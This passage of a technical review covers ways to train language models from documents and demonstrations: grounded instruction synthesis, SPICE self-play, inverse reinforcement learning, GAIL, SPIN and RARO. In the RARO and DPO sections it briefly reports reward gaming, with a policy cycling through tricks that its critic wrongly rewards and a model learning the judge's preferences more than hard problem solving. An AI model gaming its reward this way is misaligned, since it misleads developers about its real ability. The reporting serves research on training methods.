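Zhu and colleagues wanted generated instructions to sound more like requests people have a reason to make. They collected 1.92 million conversations, removed duplicates, and had Llama 3 70B Instruct score the instructions on seven criteria, such as specificity and technical accuracy. The 29,000 that met all seven became the seed set. For each instruction, the model picked out key concepts, a web search found a related page, and the model described who might have read the page and why that person would ask for help.

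They then reversed the process for new web pages, using these examples as a guide. From each page, Llama 3 8B Instruct generated a user with a motive, then wrote that user's request. For the abstract of a paper on genetic tests for thyroid samples, the user was a medical researcher developing a diagnostic tool, who asked how to design it and overcome the high false-negative rate of existing tests.

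The page supports the premise of that question but no longer serves as the answer, so the model that responds must design the tool from its own knowledge. Zhu and colleagues did not check the dataset for hallucination, and they note that training on it could lead models to produce false content.

An ablation suggests that grounding instructions in pages and situations improves them. Training on 100,000 grounded instructions gave a win rate of 15.63% on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 58.30% accuracy on GSM8K. When Llama 3 70B Instruct wrote new instructions from human examples alone, the best results were 10.85% and 45.26%, even though this model was larger than the one that wrote the grounded instructions. Part of the difference on GSM8K came from the choice of pages. Without the pages on mathematics and code, accuracy fell to 50.34%, while the win rate hardly changed.

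The 8B model was trained with DPO on answers from Llama 3 70B Instruct that a separate reward model had ranked. It then slightly exceeded its teacher's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, at 33.81% to 33.18%, but reached only 24.8% on Arena Hard, a set of more difficult requests, compared with the teacher's 44.5%. The training had probably taught it more about the qualities that the judge rewards than about solving hard problems.

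This pipeline does not reduce the need for seed data, since it started with nine times as many seed instructions as Li and colleagues had seed pairs. One of the seven sources it treated as human data was UltraChat, in which ChatGPT wrote the users' messages.

### Requirements, personas and a check

HSS-Synth includes more detail from the source document in the instruction. Qwen3-30B-A3B first selects and cleans documents from 14 fields, including law, history and psychology. It then writes an instruction that specifies the document's subject, genre, length, main points, structure and narrative voice, and a persona for the writer to adopt. This much detail makes the document easier to reproduce, but few users write such requests.

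The next step is a round-trip check that uses a judge instead of an embedding distance. The model answers the instruction without seeing the document, and the judge compares its answer with the original document. A pair passes only if the main content agrees and the instruction covers the essential information. Finally, the model answers again with the document in view, and this answer becomes the training target. Peng and colleagues call this teacher-forced answering. If the document and the instruction conflict, the model has to follow the instruction.

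The table shows averages over eight groups of benchmarks for Qwen3-8B base after training on about 230,000 pairs.

| Training data | Average |
|---|---|
| None | 50.73 |
| *LongForm*'s method, with the same documents and generating model | 37.57 |
| Detailed instructions | 51.26 |
| Detailed instructions and the check | 55.22 |
| Detailed instructions, the check and answers written with the document | 57.84 |
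| Qwen's own assistant version of the model | 60.70 |

The first large jump, from 37.57 to 51.26, may reflect a change in the answers as well as better instructions. *LongForm* uses the page itself as the answer, whereas the later variants appear to use answers that Qwen wrote. About 60% of the improvement from the check came from tests with long inputs, where the score rose from 28.37 to 47.24. Most of the gain from showing the document was in instruction following and reading comprehension.

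It is harder to tell how much of the document reached the final answer. When Qwen was shown the document, the longest passage that its answer shared with it doubled in average length, but the overlap in four-token sequences rose only from 25.1 to 27.4, so most of the wording was still Qwen's. The student models also gained little new knowledge from the documents, with MMLU at 77.07 before training and 76.81 after. Most abilities stopped improving after 10% to 33% of the data, which is consistent with the models learning how to respond rather than learning new facts.

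### Self-play with a corpus

A document can also supply the right answer to a question instead of the text of a demonstration. *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses documents this way to give self-play an outside source of labels. One model plays two roles. As the Challenger, it reads a document and writes a question with an answer $a^*$ based on the text. As the Reasoner, it answers the question without the document. A fixed rule compares the two answers, and reinforcement learning updates the model on both roles.

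The Reasoner earns 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The Challenger's reward depends on $p$, the share of the Reasoner's eight attempts that match $a^*$:

$$r_C = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\big(p(1-p) - 0.25\big)^2}{2 \cdot 0.01}\right)$$

This is 1 when half the attempts succeed, 0.82 when a quarter do, and 0.04 when all or none do. R-Zero also favours questions of medium difficulty, but it trains the solver towards the answer the solver gives most often, which was 12 in the earlier example. If a document shows that the answer is 15, SPICE trains the Reasoner towards 15.

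Liu and colleagues used 20,000 documents, half on mathematics and half on general subjects. They trained four base models and averaged the scores on eleven tests:

| Model | Before training | R-Zero | Absolute Zero | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 35.8 | 39.5 | 40.7 | 44.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 43.0 | 46.3 | 46.5 | 48.7 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 14.7 | 20.3 | 21.7 | 25.2 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 20.5 | 29.9 | 29.4 | 32.4 |

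SPICE is not distillation, because no stronger model writes the questions or answers. Using the stronger Qwen3-32B-Instruct as a fixed Challenger gave worse results, with Qwen3-4B reaching 43.0. A fixed Challenger doesn't adapt as the Reasoner improves. When Liu and colleagues froze SPICE's own Challenger at an early checkpoint, later Reasoners answered 85% of its questions correctly, up from 55%. When they froze the Reasoner instead, later Challengers reduced its success rate from 55% to 35%.

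Removing the documents lowered Qwen3-4B's score from 43.9 to 40.7. (The main results give 44.9 for the full method, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.) Self-play without documents still improved the score by 4.9 points, more than half of the full method's gain.

The ablations also call for some caution. One gives SPICE the Challenger reward from *Absolute Zero*, and its scores are identical to the separate Absolute Zero baseline's on all eleven tests. Two different training set-ups are unlikely to produce identical scores, so the ablation's scores may not come from a separate run. Their average is 40.7, the same as the result without documents.

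The choice of documents had a clearer effect. With only mathematical documents, Qwen3-4B averaged 53.4 on mathematics and 29.8 on general reasoning. With only general documents, it averaged 44.4 and 37.0. The mixture of both scored in between on each measure but had the best overall average.

### What a document can and cannot settle

One of the paper's examples uses a passage on the scale of the solar system. Early in training, the Challenger generates a simple question about the diameter of the Moon, which the passage gives as 3,475 km. Anyone can check this answer against the text, and it stays the same as the model changes. If the passage were wrong, the model would learn the error.

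Later in training, the Challenger writes a harder question, which asks for the distance to a star the size of the Sun that is exactly covered by an alien moon of the same diameter, 374,000 km from its planet. The star is about 400 times as wide as the moon, so it must be about 400 times as far away, or about 149.7 million km. The nearest option is 149.6 million km, which the passage gives as the distance from the Earth to the Sun.

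The passage gives the diameters and a number that matches the answer, but not the alien moon or the calculation. The number matches only because the Challenger chose a suitable orbit. If the Challenger had written 187,000 km instead, the correct distance would be about 74.9 million km, close to another of the four options, but an answer key copied from the passage would still list 149.6 million km.

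SPICE might not detect the mistake. The Challenger is instructed to solve its own question, but the program accepts any question in the right format. If all eight of the Reasoner's attempts reach the correct answer, none matches the faulty answer key, and the Challenger earns almost nothing. If four of the eight make the same mistake as the Challenger, the Challenger earns the full reward and the Reasoner trains towards the wrong answer.

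## 2024 to 2026: learning a reward from demonstrations

SPICE depends on answers that a program can compare with an answer key. A program can't check a poem this way, but there are thousands of good poems to learn from. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) uses only such examples, searching for a reward that would explain the behaviour they show. Developers can then use ordinary reinforcement learning to train a model to earn that reward.

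### Inferring a reward

Many rewards can explain the same behaviour, so IRL needs a rule for choosing one. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, choose the reward $r_\phi$ whose best model makes the demonstrations most likely:

$$\max_\phi \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim p_{\text{data}}} \log p_\phi(y \mid x), \qquad p_\phi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z_\phi(x)}\, p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r_\phi(x,y)/\beta}$$

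The second formula is the exact solution from RLHF. The gradient of the objective is

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_{\text{data}}} \nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim p_\phi} \nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y')\Big)$$

Each step raises the reward of the demonstrations and lowers the reward of the model's own answers. The two effects cancel when the answers have the same distribution as the demonstrations.

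Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, A and B. The reference model gives each half the time, and 80% of the demonstrations give A. With $\beta$ at 1, the demonstrations are most likely when A's reward is 1.39 higher than B's, because the best model for that reward gives A 80% of the time. SFT would reach the same distribution, and the two methods always have the same target if the reward can take any form.

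Unlike SFT, IRL produces a reward that developers can optimise harder. If they keep the gap of 1.39 but halve $\beta$, the best model gives A 94% of the time. A model could therefore do better than its demonstrators, provided they usually choose the better answer. If only 20% of demonstrators chose it, the same change would reduce its share to 6%.

Limiting the reward also changes the result. In an example from Li and colleagues, the reference model gives three answers equal probability and the only demonstration is the third. SFT moves all the probability to that answer. If the reward must lie between 0 and 1 and $\beta$ is 1, IRL gives the third answer 58% and each of the others 21%. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the limit has almost no effect, and IRL also gives the third answer nearly all the probability.

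### Adversarial imitation

Following this rule exactly would require a full run of reinforcement learning after every change to the reward. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced in 2016, instead alternates between two smaller updates. The first trains a discriminator to distinguish demonstrations from the model's answers. The second uses reinforcement learning to train the model to write answers that the discriminator classifies as demonstrations.

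With one model-written answer for every demonstration, a perfect discriminator's probability $D(x,y)$ that an answer is a demonstration follows from Bayes' rule, as in SPACE. The model's reward can then be

$$\log D(x,y) - \log\big(1 - D(x,y)\big) = \log \frac{p_{\text{data}}(y \mid x)}{p_\theta(y \mid x)}$$

Sun and van der Schaar (2024) show in *Inverse-RLignment* that training on this reward minimises $\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\text{data}})$, whereas SFT minimises $\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{data}} \,\|\, p_\theta)$.

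The direction matters when a model can't match the demonstrations exactly. Suppose 49% of the demonstrations give answer A, 49% give B and 2% give a bad answer. One model gives A 98% of the time, and B and the bad answer 1% each. Another gives A and B 30% each and the bad answer 40%. The second model is closer to the data by the SFT measure (0.42 against 1.58) because it covers both common answers. The first is closer by the reverse measure (0.63 against 0.90) because it rarely gives the bad answer. Adversarial imitation can therefore suit tasks where one good answer is enough, though it can make the answers less varied.

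### SPIN as reward learning

SPIN is the case in which the reward is the model's own log-probability ratio, the score that SPIN's main player gives to an answer. Li and colleagues reached a SPIN-like loss from IRL, without a game between two players. With the reward in this form, the IRL gradient becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_{\text{data}},\; y' \sim p_\theta}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \nabla_\theta \log \frac{p_\theta(y' \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)}\right]$$

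They stress that this gradient compares demonstrations with the model's own answers. But on average it equals the SFT gradient, for the same reason as at the start of a SPIN round, so reading SPIN as reward learning doesn't explain why it beats SFT. Two differences are that SPIN uses a logistic loss and reuses the same sampled answers for many steps.

Li and colleagues tested the effect of this reuse by sampling new answers more often. They started from the same 7-billion-parameter checkpoint as Chen and colleagues, with a leaderboard average of 59.48:

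| Total training | New answers every two epochs (SPIN) | Five times as often | Eight times as often |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 epochs | 60.32 | 60.71 | 59.85 |
| 4 epochs | 61.02 | 61.03 | 60.25 |

Li and colleagues recommend sampling five times as often as SPIN does, but after four epochs this beat SPIN by only 0.01 points. Sampling eight times as often did worse than SPIN.

They also trained a separate 1-billion-parameter reward model and used it to train a 1.4-billion-parameter language model on 10,000 demonstrations of helpful and harmless dialogue. The language model beat one trained with SFT on the same data, but the larger reward model that graded the answers had also selected the demonstrations. A test on pairs of preferred and rejected answers also suggests that reward learning can help. After SFT on the preferred answers alone, the rejected answers were more likely on average. After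 training with a separate reward or a SPIN-like one, the preferred answers were more likely, although neither method had trained on the rejected ones.

### A critic that reasons

In these experiments, a demonstration contained everything the model had to learn to write. For harder problems, people often publish an answer without the reasoning that led to it. A model that reasons before answering gives an answer $a$ to a question $q$ with probability

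$$p_\theta(a \mid q) = \sum_z p_\theta(a, z \mid q)$$

where $z$ ranges over every possible chain of reasoning. SFT would need this sum, which has far too many terms to compute. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, use IRL to avoid it. Their method, Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization (RARO), rewards the answer and leaves the model to find reasoning that leads to it.

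One language model plays two roles, a policy that answers questions and a critic that compares answers. Each training step works as follows:

1. The policy reasons about a question and answers it, 16 times over.
2. The critic sees the question, the expert's answer and one of the policy's answers. It reasons about them, then either picks the one it takes to be the expert's or declares a tie.
3. The critic earns 1 for picking the expert's answer and 0.55 for a tie. The policy earns 1 if the critic picks the policy's answer instead, and 0.6 for a tie.
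4. Reinforcement learning updates the shared model on both roles, reinforcing outputs that scored above the average of their group.

With these rewards, which are for the two mathematical tasks, a tie is the critic's best choice whenever its confidence is below 55%. Ties matter most when the policy becomes as good as the expert, because a forced choice would be a guess and the update would reinforce whichever answers happened to win. If the critic declares a tie every time, all 16 answers receive 0.6 and the policy doesn't change.

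Cai and colleagues started from Qwen2.5 models that had gone through ordinary instruction training but not training in reasoning. They used three tasks:

- **Countdown.** The model combines four numbers to make 24. GPT-5 wrote the demonstrations, and the researchers dropped problems that it could not solve.
- **DeepMath.** This is a set of about 103,000 varied maths problems. The researchers kept the reference answers and discarded the worked solutions.
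- **Poetry.** The demonstrations are about 40,000 poems from the Poetry Foundation, an American literary organisation. GPT-5 wrote a prompt for each.

The table gives accuracy for Countdown and DeepMath, with standard errors of about 1.5 and 2 points. For poetry, it gives how often GPT-5 preferred the model's poem to the published one, with a standard error of at most 2.6 points.

| Method | Countdown, 1.5B | DeepMath, 1.5B | DeepMath, 7B | Poetry, 7B |
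|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.0 | 29.6 | 44.2 | 1.2 |
| SFT | 40.7 | 35.7 | 42.3 | 5.9 |
| Repeated DPO against the model's own answers, best round | 40.4 | 33.0 | 36.9 | 5.1 |
| Reward for reasoning that makes the expert's answer more probable | 2.2 | 37.7 | 49.3 | 3.9 |
| RARO | 54.4 | 41.3 | 57.5 | 25.0 |
| Reinforcement learning with a program that checks answers | 57.7 | 50.9 | 66.2 | not possible |

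On Countdown, RARO achieved 94% of the gain from checking answers with a program, compared with 55% to 60% on DeepMath. A critic can check a Countdown answer with simple arithmetic, but it may have to solve a DeepMath problem to judge the answer. In practice, developers would use a program for both tasks, so these results mainly show how much the critic can learn without one.

The repeated DPO in the third row runs for three rounds from the SFT checkpoint and is very close to SPIN. Its accuracy on Countdown fell from 40.4% in the first round to 32.5% and then 32.2%. On DeepMath, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 36.9%, 36.5% and 32.8%, below both SFT and the untrained model. This is probably because these demonstrations contain no reasoning, so imitating them in full teaches the model to answer without reasoning.

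RARO's critic compares only the final answers, so the policy can reason freely before it answers. On one Countdown problem, with the numbers 19, 11, 48 and 6, the policy makes nineteen failed attempts before it finds 48 / (19 − (11 + 6)) = 24. Along the way it repeats several combinations and mistakenly calls 36 too low. The SFT model does not search like this, and its accuracy stays at 40.7% regardless of its token limit, while RARO's rises from 33.1% with 256 tokens to 61.3% with 4,096.

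### What keeps the training stable

GAIL-style training can fail when the policy learns a trick that the critic wrongly rewards. Cai and colleagues saw the policy cycle through a fixed set of tricks, returning to each one once the critic could no longer detect it. They therefore took half of the critic's examples from a replay buffer, a store of all the policy's past answers.

They tested each part of the design by removing it from the smallest DeepMath run, where the full method scored 41.3%:

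| Part removed | Accuracy | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Replay buffer | 35.4% | The critic's reward swung widely after about 300 steps, and the critic ended up always declaring a tie |
| The critic's reasoning | 35.9% | The critic always declared a tie, so the policy had nothing to learn from |
| Comparison with the expert's answer | 36.9% | The critic judged answers one at a time, and the policy's reward became very noisy |
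| The option of a tie | 38.6% | Accuracy fell, by less than in the runs above |
| Shared model for both roles | 39.4% | The drop is small enough to be chance |

Without the replay buffer or the critic's reasoning, RARO did no better than SFT, which scored 35.7%. With both in place, the critic came to declare a tie in about 70% of cases. Training two roles made each step 15% to 32% slower than a step of reinforcement learning with a checking program. RARO also needed more steps, because the critic has to learn its criteria before its judgements are useful.

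### Poems and other answers that no program can check

Training was less stable on poetry, which is closer to the method's intended use. The policy and critic rewards oscillated, and so did the validation score, although it rose overall. Cai and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the best validation score. Poem quality was measured only by GPT-5's judgments, so an outside model seems to have determined the stopping point, as Claude 2 did in the self-rewarding experiments.

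RARO's gains over SFT are still large. GPT-5 ranked RARO's poems above the published ones 7.8%, 17.2% and 25.0% of the time for models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, while SFT never exceeded 5.9%. When GPT-5 scored each poem by itself, the 7-billion-parameter RARO model averaged 77.3 out of 100, compared with 65.4 for SFT.

Choosing among finished answers further tests what the trained critic has learned. The policy wrote 16 answers, and the critic compared them in a knockout tournament. This raised the largest model's accuracy on DeepMath from 57.8% to 68.4%. For poems, the average score rose by two points, but the win rate stayed at 25.0%. The critic had evidently learned to recognise correct mathematics better than it had learned GPT-5's preferences in poetry. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that they could not extract a stable set of criteria from the critic, because its preferences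 could change greatly during training.

### Quality or style?

Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) argue in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that labelling all expert text good and all model text bad encourages the critic to judge by style, so it may not learn what makes the expert's text good.

Suppose experts answer correctly 90% of the time and use a certain layout 99% of the time. The model answers correctly 60% of the time and uses that layout 5% of the time, and correctness and layout are independent. The GAIL reward is then 1.8 higher for a correct answer than for a wrong one, but 7.5 higher for the experts' layout than for any other. A wrong answer in the experts' layout gets 1.6, while a correct answer in another layout gets −4.1.

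SPIN labels its text exactly this way. The trained model's answer about Horsham fits the objection because it contains a copied disclaimer and invented figures.

However, the problem should shrink if the comparison is repeated. Once the model in the example uses the expert's layout 99% of the time, layout no longer affects the reward, and the 1.8 for correctness remains. SPIN generates new answers in every round, so style can stop affecting its reward in the same way, if training lasts long enough and stays stable. The objection is stronger against a reward model that developers train once and then freeze.

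Sun and van der Schaar found evidence of the problem in frozen reward models. They had GPT-4 write demonstrations for two tasks, harmless and helpful dialogue, and fine-tuned small models on them. They trained each reward model to distinguish answers from two sources, then used it to pick the best of several answers from the SFT model. Reward models trained on GPT-4's answers and a small model's did worse than one trained on the small model's answers from before and after SFT. The small model's answers are similar in most ways before and after SFT, so the differences are more likely to reflect what it learned from the demonstrations.

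With GPT-4 as the judge, answers chosen by this last reward model beat ordinary SFT answers 68% of the time on harmlessness and lost 18%. On helpfulness, they won 93% and lost 3%. The results were similar to those of a reward model trained on human preference labels, somewhat better on harmlessness and somewhat worse on helpfulness. GPT-4 had also written the demonstrations, so its style may have influenced the judgments.

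Yet the same paper has a result that favours SPIN. Sun and van der Schaar also applied DPO directly, with GPT-4's answers as preferred and the starting model's as rejected. This scored higher on both tasks than DPO on human preference pairs. Style differences are a poor guide for ranking answers from a single model, but a model in training can gain from learning the demonstrator's style as well as its content.

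### Agreement and corrupted reasoning

Fanconi and colleagues try to remove the clue by putting text from both sources on both sides. Their method, R-AIRL, trains its critic on full chains of reasoning:

- **Good examples** are the expert's reasoning and any model reasoning that reaches the expert's final answer.
- **Bad examples** are model reasoning that reaches a different answer and corrupted copies of the expert's reasoning. For school maths, a program changes a number, flips an operator or swaps the final answer with an earlier figure. For the other tasks, ChatGPT writes plausible reasoning towards a wrong answer.

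An ablation with a 3-billion-parameter model on GSM8K supports the objection. When the critic learned only to separate expert text from model text, the policy reached 31% accuracy. Using agreement with the expert's answer raised accuracy to 56% and the reward's correlation with correctness from 0.18 to 0.47. Adding all the corruptions raised that correlation to 0.54 and lowered the reward's correlation with formatting from 0.28 to 0.11. The corruptions made the critic better at choosing among the policy's answers but did not make the policy more accurate.

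This doesn't isolate the effect of style, because agreement also tells the critic which answers are correct. If the expert is always right, checking for agreement is the same as checking the answer, although Fanconi and colleagues describe the method as needing no external verifier. They also trained models with a direct reward for correct answers. Each cell gives accuracy after SFT, after R-AIRL with a reward on the final token, and after training on the direct reward:

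| Model | GSM8K | MMLU-Pro (a harder MMLU) | MedReason (medical questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1, 85.8, 89.0 | 48.1, 48.5, 53.5 | 65.4, 67.1, 69.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.6, 80.6, 83.3 | 47.2, 43.3, 48.4 | 79.5, 77.6, 82.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 76.6, 90.4, 91.6 | 53.9, 55.6, 57.1 | 67.4, 68.9, 71.8 |

R-AIRL beat SFT in seven of nine cases, though several margins are within the error. The direct reward was better in all nine. Rewarding agreement directly is therefore simpler and works better as a training signal when answers can be compared. R-AIRL can't form its two groups when answers can't be compared, as with poems.

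After training, its critic can also score reasoning without knowing the answer. Choosing the best of 16 attempts by the critic's score improved accuracy in 26 of 27 settings. The largest gain, 17.4 points, came from a policy that had fallen to 38.4% after training with a reward on every token. These dense rewards were often unstable because the policy learned from every error the critic made.

The critic can also help find the first mistake in a solution. Fanconi and colleagues changed one number or operator in a correct solution and looked for the sharpest drop in the reward. With Llama 3.1 8B, the sharpest drop was within one token of the change 66% of the time, compared with 12% by chance. The critic had trained on the same kinds of change, so it may do worse on mistakes that models make naturally.

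RARO is the main evidence that a critic can learn quality from source labels alone. It gives the critic no labels for correctness, yet it nearly matched a checking program on Countdown. Countdown's final answers are short expressions with little room for style, and the critic reasons about them and keeps training as the policy changes. Poems have much more style for a critic to recognise, and that style is harder to separate from quality.

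### Showing the model the demonstration

A model can also learn from a demonstration by reading it. In demonstration-conditioned self-distillation, the teacher is the model with a demonstration $d$ in its prompt, and the student is the same model without it. The student writes an answer and trains towards the probabilities that the teacher gives to the same text, for example by minimising

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, p_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid x, d)\big)$$

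This amounts to a reward of $\log \frac{p_{\text{teacher}}(y \mid x, d)}{p_\theta(y \mid x)}$, which has the form of the GAIL reward but needs no critic. If a model solves a kind of problem 30% of the time by itself and 70% of the time after reading a worked example, a student that matched its teacher would reach 70%. The teacher also writes much like the student, so the student has less to learn about style. The method's weakness is that it depends on the teacher using the demonstration well. If the teacher copies the conclusion without being able to derive it, the student learns to state conclusions it cannot derive.

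Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) use self-distillation for continual learning, in which a model keeps learning after its initial training. Fanconi and colleagues consider that work complementary to their own because it does not produce a separate reward for ranking answers or locating errors.

### Have models surpassed their demonstrations?

The clearest case of a model scoring above its demonstrator came from SFT alone, without reward learning. On the harmlessness task, publicly available reward models scored Sun and van der Schaar's small model higher after SFT than GPT-4, which had written the demonstrations. GPT-4's filter had blocked some of the harmful test prompts, which may have lowered GPT-4's score. On the helpfulness task, the small model did not reach GPT-4's level after SFT.

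On Countdown and DeepMath, the demonstrations are correct answers, so a model can at best match them, and models trained with RARO fell well short. In poetry, a model could surpass the demonstrations. A model as good as the published poets would win about half of its comparisons with their poems. Cai and colleagues' best model won a quarter, with GPT-5 as the only judge.
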